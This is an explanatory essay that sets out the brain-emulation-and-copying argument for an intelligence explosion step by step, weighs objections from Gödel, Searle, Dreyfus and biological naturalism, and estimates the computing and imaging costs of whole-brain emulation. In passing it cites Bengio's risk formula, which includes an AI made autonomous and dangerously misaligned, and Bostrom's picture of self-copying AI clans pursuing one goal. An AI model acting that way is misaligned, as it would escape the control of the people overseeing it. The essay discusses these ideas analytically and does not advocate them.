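# The argument from brain emulation and copying to an intelligence explosion, and how well each step is supported

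## Stating the argument so that it can be checked

The argument from brain emulation and copying to an intelligence explosion starts from the premise that the brain is a physical machine. If it is, a computer could reproduce what it does, and the result would be a digital mind. People can copy anything digital, so one such mind could become thousands or millions, and the copies could share what they learned. Together they would amount to a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. If they were put to work on AI research, they would build better AI, which would build better AI in turn, in a runaway process called an intelligence explosion.

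Parts of the argument date back to 1965. It now appears mostly in debates about the risks of advanced AI, usually at about the length of the paragraph above. At that length, it is hard to say exactly which step one would reject.

### Neurons, networks and weights

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells through branching fibres and sends its own signal out along another fibre. A synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to another. The strength of a synapse is how hard a signal from one cell pushes the next towards firing, and it changes with experience. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) wrote in *After Life* that what an animal learns is stored in these changeable connections. A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), then both at Oxford, put the number of synaptic strengths at 10^14 (a hundred trillion)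 or more in their technical report *Whole Brain Emulation*.

An artificial neural network is a computer program loosely based on this arrangement. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training means showing the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. The weights store what the network has learned, so copying the file that contains them copies the learning. Nobody can copy a brain's learning this way, because its synaptic strengths are features of living tissue that someone would have to measure first.

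An emulation is a computer model built from such measurements. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. Suppose a system's state x changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its outputs depend on x. A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its state also changes by f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. A chess program that happened to choose a grandmaster's moves would simulate the grandmaster's play, but an emulation would have to reach those moves through the same internal causes, at whatever level of detail turns out to matter.

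### The six steps

Written out as premises, with what each has to deliver before the next can start, the argument is this:

1. **A computer could in principle reproduce what a brain does.** No ingredient of intelligent behaviour may lie beyond what a computer can supply. Cost and dates do not enter yet.
2. **People will manage it, by emulating a brain or training a network.** The product must be a working human-level AI, one at least as capable as an average human across cognitive tasks. A proof that such a thing could exist gives step 3 nothing to copy.
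3. **Many copies can run.** A copy is one running instance that starts from the same stored state as the others. There must be enough chips and electricity to run a great many at a useful speed. If the first digital mind fills the largest computer on Earth, the argument waits here until computers improve.
4. **Their learning can be combined.** What one copy learns has to reach the rest without each of them repeating the lesson, and without damage to what they already knew.
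5. **The result is superintelligent.** The group must greatly outperform the best humans in nearly every domain, which is a good deal more than getting through a mountain of ordinary work.
6. **Its work on AI sets off an explosion.** Each round of improvement must help the next one along enough that progress does not peter out.

### Where the steps come from

Step 6, the last in the chain, is the oldest. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and so on. His argument doesn't involve scanning or copying brains, but he thought people would have to understand more about the brain, or about thought, or both, before they could design the machine.

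Nearly everything else appears in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978). Moravec reasoned that evolution works with limited time and resources, so anything it has produced cannot be impossibly hard to design. He then described a surgeon, probably a machine, replacing a living brain about 100 neurons at a time with programs that do the same job, until the whole mind runs on a computer. The mind's owner could then speed the program up a thousandfold and copy it into one other machine or a thousand. Moravec thought two copies could later merge their memories, but only once people adequately understood how the programs that make up a human are organised.

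For most of the essay, Moravec did not connect this to self-improvement. He expected engineered robots to redesign their own hardware and software, while transferred humans would copy and merge themselves mainly to keep up. The essay joins the two ideas only in its closing pages, where everything fuses into one expanding mind. His timing was also off, since he supposed that affordable hardware equal to a human was ten years away. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) traces how his estimate of the computing power required rose from one trillion to 100 trillion operations per second, with a $1,000 computer reaching the higher figure around 2030.

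In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considered what would follow if emulated humans, or "uploads", arrived before anyone worked out how to design an AI. He compared emulation to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who understands a program's language can port it without understanding what the program does. Similarly, people could reproduce a brain knowing only how its small units respond to one another. Emulation therefore removes Good's requirement that people understand thought first, which explains why it appeals to those who expect AI design to be very hard.

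In Hanson's essay, uploads multiply as fast as factories can make hardware for them, and wages fall to near the lowest that any suitable upload will accept. But the uploads remain people, and copies of the same person diverge as their experiences differ. A large family of copies may do badly in creative trades because its members think too much alike. The essay ends with an overcrowded labour market, so a reader could accept all of it and still have no reason to accept steps 4, 5 and 6.

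Sandberg and Bostrom's report, which grew out of a 2007 workshop, turned the emulation half of step 2 into an engineering programme with a list of assumptions that experiments could test. Steps 3 to 5 are stated most fully in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that forms the body of AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom wrote that software minds could make arbitrarily many exact copies to fill the available hardware. A "copy clan" of programs with one shared goal would avoid the quarrels and conflicting aims that slow human organisations. A billion copies of an AI program could periodically synchronise their databases, so that each knew what any of them had learned in the past hour. Popular versions of the argument tend to omit Bostrom's parenthetical qualification that this needs a standard format for storing knowledge,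 which first-generation brain emulations would not have.

The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio reduced the argument to two hypotheses in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023). Hypothesis 1 is that human-level intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines. Bengio wrote that rejecting it requires either believing in a supernatural ingredient of intelligence or giving up computational functionalism, the view that intelligence consists of causal relationships and computations that do not depend on the particular hardware. Hypothesis 2 is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass human intelligence because of the advantages of digital hardware. A program can copy itself to many computers, pool what all the copies have learned, and read far more than a person could in a lifetime.

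There is a gap between these two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1, as Bengio words it, is about what is possible, which is step 1. Hypothesis 2 begins with a machine that already learns as well as a human, which is the product of step 2. Bengio joins them with an "i.e.", as though hypothesis 1 being true meant that we understand the principles behind human-level learning. But people can know that something is possible without understanding how to build it, just as they could see from birds that flight was possible long before they could build an aeroplane. Bengio's later claims are more careful and apply only once the principles are known, but a reader who takes the two hypotheses alone could miss step 2.

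### Chalmers's emulation argument

The most exact statement of the opening steps is by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- (i) A human brain is a kind of machine.
- (ii) Before long, people will be able to emulate that machine.
- (iii) Emulating it would produce AI.
- (iv) So AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. "Defeaters" are things that stop people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban.

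Chalmers supports premise (i) by appealing to biology. Every other organ seems to be a system of law-governed parts interacting in law-governed ways, and the brain appears to be no exception. A few philosophers disagree, mostly because they think something non-physical helps to control behaviour. Chalmers, who has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, does not think the question is entirely settled.

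Two arguments support premise (ii). The first is that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, so it can emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. That makes emulation possible in principle, but the premise is that people will actually be able to do it within centuries. Sandberg and Bostrom make the same distinction: even if every physically computable process can run on a computer, it does not follow that emulating a brain is feasible. The premise therefore depends on the second argument, which extrapolates from the continuing growth in our ability to understand and simulate biological machines. Chalmers sees no limit to that growth.

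Premise (iii) is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers stipulates that intelligence here means behaviour and dispositions to behave. An emulation that reproduces a brain's behaviour counts as intelligent whether or not it is conscious or truly understands anything. The stipulation keeps a large philosophical dispute out of the argument without making the conclusion much less important, since a machine that produces superintelligent outputs would change the world either way.

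So the emulation argument covers steps 1 and 2 and stops at human level. To go higher, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to make more of it. Emulation is not obviously extendible. Chalmers compares it to biological reproduction, which reliably makes human-level intelligence but can't be made to produce more intelligent children just by doing it better. Likewise, past a certain point, a more accurate emulation is only a more accurate copy of the same person. Chalmers thinks emulations would still help, because they could run on faster hardware or in large clusters, people could modify them, and they could assist in the search for an extendible method. But getting beyond human level still requires some other path. Copying and pooling, in steps 3 and 4, are one attempt to supply that path, but they are not part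 of his formal argument.

### Two versions of the argument

Much confusion comes from conflating two versions of the argument. In the emulation version, the digital mind is a scanned and emulated human brain. In the trained-network version, it is an artificial neural network, and the brain serves only as evidence that such a mind is possible. Both versions need the same six steps, but each step has different requirements in each version.

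| Step | Emulation version | Trained-network version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible in principle | A computer must be able to reproduce the brain's own workings | A computer must be able to match what the brain achieves, by any means |
| 2. People manage it | Scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the model | A training method that reaches human level |
| 3. Many copies | Cost per copy depends on how much biological detail the model needs | Cost per copy is the cost of running the network |
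| 4. Combined learning | A way to transfer memories between brains that no one designed for it | A way to combine changes to weights that share one layout |
| 5. Superintelligence | Human minds must exceed human limits through speed, number or modification | The network may start above human level at some tasks and below it at others |
| 6. Explosion | Some other method must take over, since better emulation does not mean more intelligence | Researchers, human or artificial, must keep finding better training methods |

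An objection to one version of the argument can leave the other unaffected. If a faithful emulation required modelling individual molecules, emulation might be out of reach for centuries, but the trained-network version would be no weaker. If trained networks hit a ceiling because they lack something that evolution built into brains, emulation could still work, because it would copy whatever the networks lack. Even a proof that no computer can reproduce the brain's workings would affect the two versions differently. It would refute the emulation version. It would also remove the trained-network version's best evidence that human-level machines are possible, but a network might still reach human-level results in its own way.

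Defenders can exploit the same ambiguity, often without meaning to. The brain makes step 1 look secure, and the success of trained networks makes step 4 look easy. A listener who hears both together may not notice that the argument has switched from brains to trained networks.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a reader gives each of the six steps a probability of 0.9 and treats them as independent. The chance that all six hold is then 0.9^6, or about 0.53. At 0.8 each, it is about 0.26. The conclusion can therefore be unlikely even when every step is likely. This calculation is a useful check on an argument that sounds plausible, but it can easily produce a probability that is too high or too low.

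The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the steps are independent. The correct product uses conditional probabilities, multiplying the chance of step 1 by the chance of step 2 given step 1, then by the chance of step 3 given both, and so on. If each of the six steps has a 0.9 chance of holding when considered alone, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. It is 0.9 if the steps always fail together, and 0.4 if no two ever do, because the six 0.1 chances of failure then add up to 0.6. Success at one step can also make a later step more or less likely. A company that has trained a human-level network on thousands of machines probably has the hardware to run many copies of it, so success at step 2 raises the odds of step 3. An emulation that works only at a very fine level of biological detail would pass step 2 but make step 3 less likely, because each copy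 would need so much computing power.

A reader's own uncertainty also makes the steps correlated. Suppose half of a group of experts give each of the six steps a probability of 0.9 and the other half give each step 0.5. Averaging the estimates for each step gives 0.7, and multiplying those averages gives 0.12 for the whole argument. Multiplying each expert's estimates first and then averaging the products gives 0.27, more than twice as much. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio recommends averaging the products in a similar calculation of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

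Bengio's formula also shows how to handle alternative routes. A is the probability that people will soon know how to build superhuman AI affordably. Given that knowledge, B is the probability that someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal, and C is the probability that someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the probability that existing defences will hold. The risk is then roughly A × (1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)) × (1 − D). The middle factor is the probability that at least one of the two routes occurs. If B and C are both 0.5, this factor is 0.75, whereas multiplying B and C as though both routes were necessary would give 0.25.

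Step 2 has this either/or form, since either a brain emulation or a trained network would satisfy it. The two routes have to be followed separately through the later steps, because the route taken at step 2 changes the probability of those steps. In an invented example, each route has a 0.5 chance at step 2, and at step 4 emulations have a 0.2 chance and networks 0.9. The emulation route then gets through both steps with probability 0.10 and the network route with probability 0.45, and the chance that at least one does is about 0.51 if they are independent. Combining the routes at each step and then multiplying gives 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69. This is too high, mostly because it counts cases in which emulation succeeds at step 2 and a network that nobody managed to train succeeds at step 4.

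The two routes are also linked. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that work on emulation would probably contribute to neuromorphic AI, which borrows design principles from the brain, before it produced even a crude emulated mind. Progress towards the emulation version would then make something closer to the trained-network version more likely.

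Some routes to an intelligence explosion skip steps. Good's machine does not have to be copied, so that route skips steps 3 and 4. Chalmers notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers in 1985. If enough of them, each no better than a good human, could speed up AI research sufficiently, the explosion would produce the superintelligence, so step 5 would not have to come first. Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps therefore gives an estimate for this one path only. Even if that estimate is low, an intelligence explosion by some path could be more likely.

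Unstated steps have the opposite effect. In the emulation version, step 2 depends on several claims that Sandberg and Bostrom list. Brain activity must be computable, at least in every respect that affects behaviour. There must be some scale, between atoms and the whole brain, below which the details don't matter. People must understand the components at that scale well enough to model them, a buildable computer must be able to run the model, and modelling the brain and some parts of the body must be enough. A reader who wrote 0.9 beside step 2 may not have considered all of these. The six steps also leave out motive and permission, which Chalmers covers with the words "absent defeaters". People might be able to run a million copies of a digital mind but decide not to, or the law might forbid it.

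But anyone can also lower the argument's overall probability by splitting a premise into smaller ones and assigning 0.9 to each. Twelve steps at 0.9 multiply to 0.28, even though splitting the premise added no evidence. Estimating each step's probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps are true guards against this. Many of those probabilities will be well above 0.9, and one or two may be far below it.

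## Checking whether a computer could reproduce a brain in principle

The positive case for step 1 comes from Chalmers's emulation argument: the brain consists of law-governed parts, and a computer can simulate such parts as closely as we like by dividing time and space into finer pieces. A big enough computer could therefore follow a brain's molecules from moment to moment, work out which signals would go to the muscles, and send them to a robot instead.

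To refute this argument, a critic would have to show that intelligent behaviour depends on something no computation can supply or even approximate. The most technical attempt to show this uses mathematical logic.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to take any consistent system S that can handle a moderate amount of arithmetic and construct a sentence, G(S), that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved G(S), it would have proved something false. So a consistent S cannot prove G(S), which means G(S) is true.

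The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, turned this into an argument that the mind is not a machine:

1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed operations corresponds to some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(S).
3. A human who follows Gödel's proof can see that G(S) is true.
4. So the human is not that machine. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so the human is not a machine at all.

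Adding G(S) to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Lucas held that even a machine with a procedure for adding infinitely many Gödel sentences would still have one it couldn't prove.

The weak point is line 3. Gödel's proof establishes that *if* S is consistent, then G(S) is true, and Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that S can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G(S) is true, someone also has to know that S is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem shows a consistent S cannot prove about itself. The human therefore has an advantage over the machine only if the human can tell that S is consistent. We can probably do that for a textbook system of arithmetic, but there is no reason to think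 we could do it for a system as complicated as a brain. Paul Benacerraf similarly argued in 1967 that we might be machines that could never understand our own specification. Hilary Putnam raised a different objection, that we might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply.

Lucas replied to Putnam that people drop contradictions when they notice them, so they are fallible but not inconsistent in the way a formal system can be. He replied to Benacerraf that other mathematicians, and computers, could help someone work out G(S). Neither reply answers the objection it addresses, because correcting mistakes does not prove that people are consistent, and help with writing down G(S) does not show that it is true.

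The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that if some system F captured our reasoning, we could check each of F's axioms and rules and see that F was sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Chalmers answers that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, and the simulation would take in a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no". Logicians could convert it into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated and hard to check as the brain itself.

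The same book contains a subtler argument, which most commentators missed. Suppose a mathematician assumes that she is F. She is certain that her reasoning is sound, so F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F". She therefore knows that G(F′) is true. But if she is F, she now has exactly the powers of F′, and F′ cannot prove G(F′). Penrose concluded from this contradiction that she is not F.

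Chalmers thinks Penrose should have rejected the assumption that we can be certain of our own soundness, rather than the assumption that a formal system can capture our reasoning. He considers any reasoner that can do arithmetic, draw ordinary inferences and tell what it believes, and that is certain of its own consistency. For such a reasoner, there is a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". The reasoner can work out that believing G would lead it into contradiction. Since it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe G. But that is what G states, so it now believes G and has contradicted itself. This happens whether or not the reasoner is a formal system. The history of mathematics offers independent reasons to give up certainty about our own soundness. The computer scientist Drew McDermott cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour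 theorem, which stood for 11 years before anyone found the error. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such slips and that only their "unassailable" beliefs need to be sound, but McDermott found that notion too vague to support the argument.

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem, arguing in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Krajewski (2020) likewise concludes in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* that the theorems alone do not rule out a mechanical mind.

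Lucas claimed only that the mind is better than any given machine in one respect. Even if he were right, a machine that matched people at everything except recognising its own Gödel sentence would still be human-level AI, since most people have never recognised a Gödel sentence. His being right would weaken the emulation version of the argument more, because nobody could say in advance what else depended on the uncomputable part of the brain.

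### Rules, bodies and unusual hardware

Another early critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argued in 1972 that human thought does not consist of following rules. He was criticizing the AI of the time, in which programmers wrote knowledge down as symbols and explicit instructions for manipulating them. His criticism of that method still holds up, but it doesn't show that computers can't reproduce a brain. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus allowed that the brain could be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple units. A computer can run such a network by following rules for multiplying and adding, without any rules about driving or chess.

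Other critics hold that intelligence depends on having a body or a culture. Chalmers replies that engineers can put the system in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. Either approach would take more resources, but the objection doesn't identify anything a computer cannot do.

Chalmers also replies to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus that an artificial mind need not be a classical computer, or a computer of any kind. Penrose thinks the brain exploits non-algorithmic quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Other scientists doubt that quantum effects can influence neurons much in warm, floppy brain tissue. But if Penrose is right, people could presumably build a device that uses the same processes. Chalmers gives a similar answer to the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that humans have powers beyond any Turing machine,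 the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. If nature gave us those powers, engineers might be able to use them too. Bringsjord also gave no reason to think that any human is near the upper limit of what a Turing machine can do, so a Turing machine may still be able to reach superintelligence.

This reply works for Chalmers, who concludes only that AI will exist. It is much less useful to someone who wants to copy that AI, because steps 3 and 4 assume that a mind's entire state can be stored in a file. A mind that depended on the quantum or analogue details of one device might be about as hard to copy as a brain. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) discusses a related idea of Geoffrey Hinton's called mortal computation, in which a program cannot outlive its hardware because it cannot run on anything else. Anyone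 who defends step 1 by appealing to hardware other than ordinary computers therefore needs a new argument for step 3.

### Analogue signals and noise

A digital computer works in discrete steps with numbers of limited precision. The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously, chemicals diffuse between cells, and the timing of neurons' firing is partly random. Seth is right that a Turing machine can generally only approximate processes like these.

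But exactness would matter only if the brain relied on it, and noise makes that unlikely. Suppose a neuron's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts, with random noise of a tenth of a millivolt. It then has roughly 1,000 reliably distinguishable levels, which ten binary digits can record. Standard computer arithmetic uses 53. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* describes analyses in which networks of continuous-valued units gain "hypercomputational" powers, beyond those of any Turing machine. Those powers generally require unlimited precision, which a noisy cell lacks.

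If the brain is chaotic, so that tiny differences grow quickly, an emulation will soon drift away from what the original brain would have done. But the original brain would also diverge from itself if it could live through the same morning twice with different random noise. An emulation therefore only has to behave in one of the ways the person might have behaved, with about the right frequencies, which does not require unlimited precision. A small error that always pushed in the same direction could still spoil those frequencies, so the model still has to be accurate enough to avoid such errors.

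### Behaviour without understanding

The philosopher John Searle (1980) accepted for the sake of argument that a computer might behave exactly like a person, but denied that it would understand anything. He imagined an English speaker alone in a room, using a rulebook to choose which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. The replies look fluent to readers outside, but the person does everything a computer running the program would do without understanding them. The most common answer to this "Chinese room" argument is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and notes. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

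Ned Block (1981) raised a different objection. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some length, finds the ones that begin as the present conversation has begun, and reads off the next line. It would converse as well as a person without doing anything we would want to call thinking. Such a machine is possible in principle but not in practice. If the user had only ten sensible things to type at each turn, a conversation of 100 turns would need 10^100 stored branches, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

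Chalmers thinks that a system with the brain's internal organisation as well as its outputs would have a mind, but his argument doesn't depend on this because he defines intelligence by behaviour. Searle and Block both accept that the machine could behave intelligently, and the later steps require only that behaviour. For example, a working chip design is just as useful to step 6 if its designer understood nothing. The definition leaves open whether a digital mind has experiences or interests, which should matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to run a million of them.

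Lucas, Penrose, Bringsjord and Dreyfus all claim that computers will actually fail at something, so defenders of the emulation argument have to answer them on their merits.

Dualism threatens step 1 only if something non-physical changes what people do in a way that no computation could imitate. Many dualists about consciousness don't believe this, and a consciousness that has no effect on behaviour wouldn't stop a computer from reproducing that behaviour. If a non-physical mind does intervene, some neurons must fire, or fail to fire, in ways that their physical circumstances don't explain. Chalmers sees little evidence of this, but neuroscientists can't observe every neuron closely enough to rule it out, and he considers this perhaps the most important remaining objection.

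### What the biological views deny

Most of the recent objections from biology concern consciousness rather than ability. Seth defines intelligence as what a system can do, and consciousness as there being something it is like to be that system. On his version of biological naturalism, only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, and uses the predictions to keep the body alive. He traces this self-maintenance down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own material. If experience arises from that activity, a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense.

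Seth says these positive arguments apply to consciousness, not to the brain's cognitive functions in general, so a reader could accept all of them and still accept step 1.

Seth's view leads to an objection about ability only if some task requires consciousness. If only living things are conscious, no ordinary computer could do such a task. Seth allows that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence, although he thinks it plausible that the laws of nature allow either one without the other. The objection needs an example of such a task, and there are fewer candidates as AI improves. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes AI as rapidly acquiring language, vision, memory, attention and autonomy, and reports broad agreement among scientists that current systems are not conscious. If those scientists are right, none of these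 abilities requires consciousness, at least in the form that AI systems have them.

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel separates biological naturalists who think computers can never behave in sufficiently sophisticated ways from those who think they could do so and still lack consciousness. Only the first group disputes step 1. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule out their position, but he calls it speculative because fast digital machines approximate analogue and parallel processes well. It also has the awkward implication that, if frogs are conscious, no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's behaviour.

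"Biological computationalism", a proposal by Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, falls between the two camps. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they agree that brains compute but deny that they do so as digital computers do. Brains mix discrete events such as spikes with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, and a tight energy budget shapes how they work. Most importantly, according to Milinkovic and Aru, changing a brain's physical implementation changes its computation, whereas the same computer program can run on different chips. They think consciousness may require this kind of organisation, though perhaps not living tissue. They also write that digital systems can become more capable, so they don't deny step 1 in the behavioural sense. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025)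 interprets their view similarly, as an objection to current digital systems and not to artificial consciousness as such.

These biologists' findings are a problem for replacing neurons one at a time, as Moravec's surgeon did with small groups of them. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) uses the same thought experiment to argue that an upload would be conscious, assuming a computer can reproduce what each component does. Seth doubts that silicon neurons could do this. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes straight through cell membranes, so a replacement neuron might have to detect it at an impractical number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which a silicon neuron would not need to do. A computer model of the entire brain could include the nitric oxide and the damaging chemicals, so these findings don't show that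 emulation is impossible. But each one is a further process that the model may have to represent, which would make emulation more expensive.

### From computable to affordable

Step 1 is therefore well supported, provided that it concerns behaviour. People go wrong when they use it as evidence for step 2, and a rough calculation shows how large the gap between them is.

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and is mostly water, so it contains roughly 10^26 atoms. Programs that simulate molecules atom by atom advance about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) at a time, because chemical bonds vibrate so quickly. Simulating one second of brain activity therefore takes about 10^15 steps. If each atom needs 1,000 arithmetic operations per step, mostly to add up the forces from its neighbours, the total is 10^26 × 10^15 × 10^3 = 10^44 operations.

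The fastest supercomputer in the June 2026 TOP500 ranking was LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second (TOP500, 2026). It would need about 4.5 × 10^25 seconds, or about 100 million times the age of the universe, to simulate one second of the brain. The simulation would still be infeasible even if several of the inputs to this estimate were wrong by a factor of 100.

Ignoring the water and most of the chemistry greatly reduces the computation, but not enough. The brain has about 2 × 10^21 protein molecules. If a program tracked only those, using 100 operations per protein for each microsecond step, simulating one second of brain activity would require 2 × 10^29 operations, which would take LineShine about 2,900 years.

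Faster computers may not be enough to make the atom-by-atom version feasible. Keeping pace with a living brain would take about 85 doublings of LineShine's speed, or 170 years at one doubling every two years, which is within the centuries that Chalmers allows. But physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. If each operation erased one bit, the computer would use 3 × 10^23 watts, nearly two million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Computers that erase almost nothing could avoid this limit in theory, but nobody has built one on close to the necessary scale.

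This calculation treats atoms as small balls that push and pull on one another. An exact quantum simulation on an ordinary computer is far more demanding. In general, each extra particle with two possible states doubles the number of values the computer has to store, so 300 such particles would require more values than there are atoms in the observable universe. The simulation is still computable in the sense that step 1 requires.

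Chalmers has suggested that brute-force physical emulation could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding. If brute force means simulating every molecule, these figures rule it out for any computer we can foresee. People would have to leave out nearly all of the physical detail, and knowing what they can safely omit is itself a theoretical understanding of the brain. Chalmers offers a rough, intuitive timetable that allows until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections very well, another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

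Biological computationalism, though proposed as a view about consciousness, also challenges the emulation version of the argument. An emulation can save computing power only if there is a scale below which the details don't matter, as Sandberg and Bostrom assume. *From cacophony to hierarchy (2026)* summarises Milinkovic and Aru as holding that a change in activity at one scale alters the entire computation. Taken strictly, this would mean that an emulation couldn't safely leave out detail at any scale. That is probably too strong, since brain cells replace most of their proteins within weeks or months and people keep memories for decades, so the exact state of every molecule cannot matter. Researchers can also test the claim with measures, described by Seth, of whether knowing the small-scale details improves predictions of large-scale activity. Computers are designed so that it doesn't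 when they are working properly, but researchers would have to find out whether it does in a brain.

The trained-network version needs a different argument that what is possible can be achieved. Chalmers, like Moravec, argued that because evolution produced intelligence, people should be able to as well, and he added that designers with foresight should be much faster than a blind process. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone asking the question would live on such a planet, and evolving intelligence would look easy to them. Intelligence also evolved separately in other animals, such as octopuses, which is some evidence that human intelligence was not just luck. But Chalmers conceded enough to rely on the evolutionary argument less than on emulation, so the trained-network version needs evidence from what training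 has achieved.

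## Estimating what it takes to scan and simulate a human brain

Step 2 of the emulation version of the argument requires people to scan a human brain and run the result on a computer as a working mind. Sandberg and Bostrom worked out in 2008 what that would involve, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reviewed how much the tools had improved since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). All of the tools are much better, but none yet works on a whole mammalian brain at the resolution an emulation needs.

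Scanning and simulating a human brain has seven stages. Researchers would record the activity of a living brain, preserve and slice the brain, image the slices, trace the wiring from one image to the next, infer how each neuron and synapse behaves, run the model, and connect it to a body.

The resulting model might still not be an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard that includes a complete connectome with verified synapses, diverse cell types, and connections that grow and disappear with experience. The model must also include several interacting neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how many neurons respond at once. Each neuron must have several electrical compartments, and the model must represent events lasting microseconds. The standard determines only whether a model counts as an emulation, so a model could meet it and still be a poor likeness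 of the original brain. No existing model of any animal meets the standard.

### Recording a living brain

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not when they fire or how strongly they affect one another. Researchers need recordings from living animals to set a brain model's parameters, and later to test its predictions.

Electrodes can time individual spikes to the millisecond, but they record only a few thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging, in which scientists engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope, can record far more. One group has filmed about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex this way, but at two frames a second, too slow to distinguish most individual spikes. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at single-spike resolution. The nearest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the neurons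 of a worm, at lower speeds.

Sampling 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements a second. The million-neuron mouse recording produces two million, nearly nine million times fewer. Better cameras won't close this gap, because brain tissue scatters light and current methods can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record every neuron in a mouse at useful speeds. In humans, researchers can record single neurons only in clinical settings and from tiny patches of brain.

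Researchers emulating a human brain would therefore have to skip this stage almost entirely and infer from dead tissue what they could not measure in a living brain.

### Slicing and imaging

Dead tissue is easier to work with because the scan can take as long as it needs. Technicians preserve the brain chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, which destroys it. They then use one of three methods to image each slice at about 10 nanometres per pixel, which is fine enough to show single synapses.

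Electron microscopy has produced nearly all existing connectomes, but it is slow, and its grey images show little about which molecules a synapse contains. Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a polymer, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, that swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. Ordinary light microscopes can then resolve structures that were previously too small, and coloured labels can mark particular proteins. X-ray microscopy can image much thicker pieces, so the tissue needs fewer cuts, but it has resolved individual synapses only under special laboratory conditions.

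All three would need a very large number of machines. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that the imaging needed to map a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume, so imaging one in the same time would take more than 50,000 microscopes.

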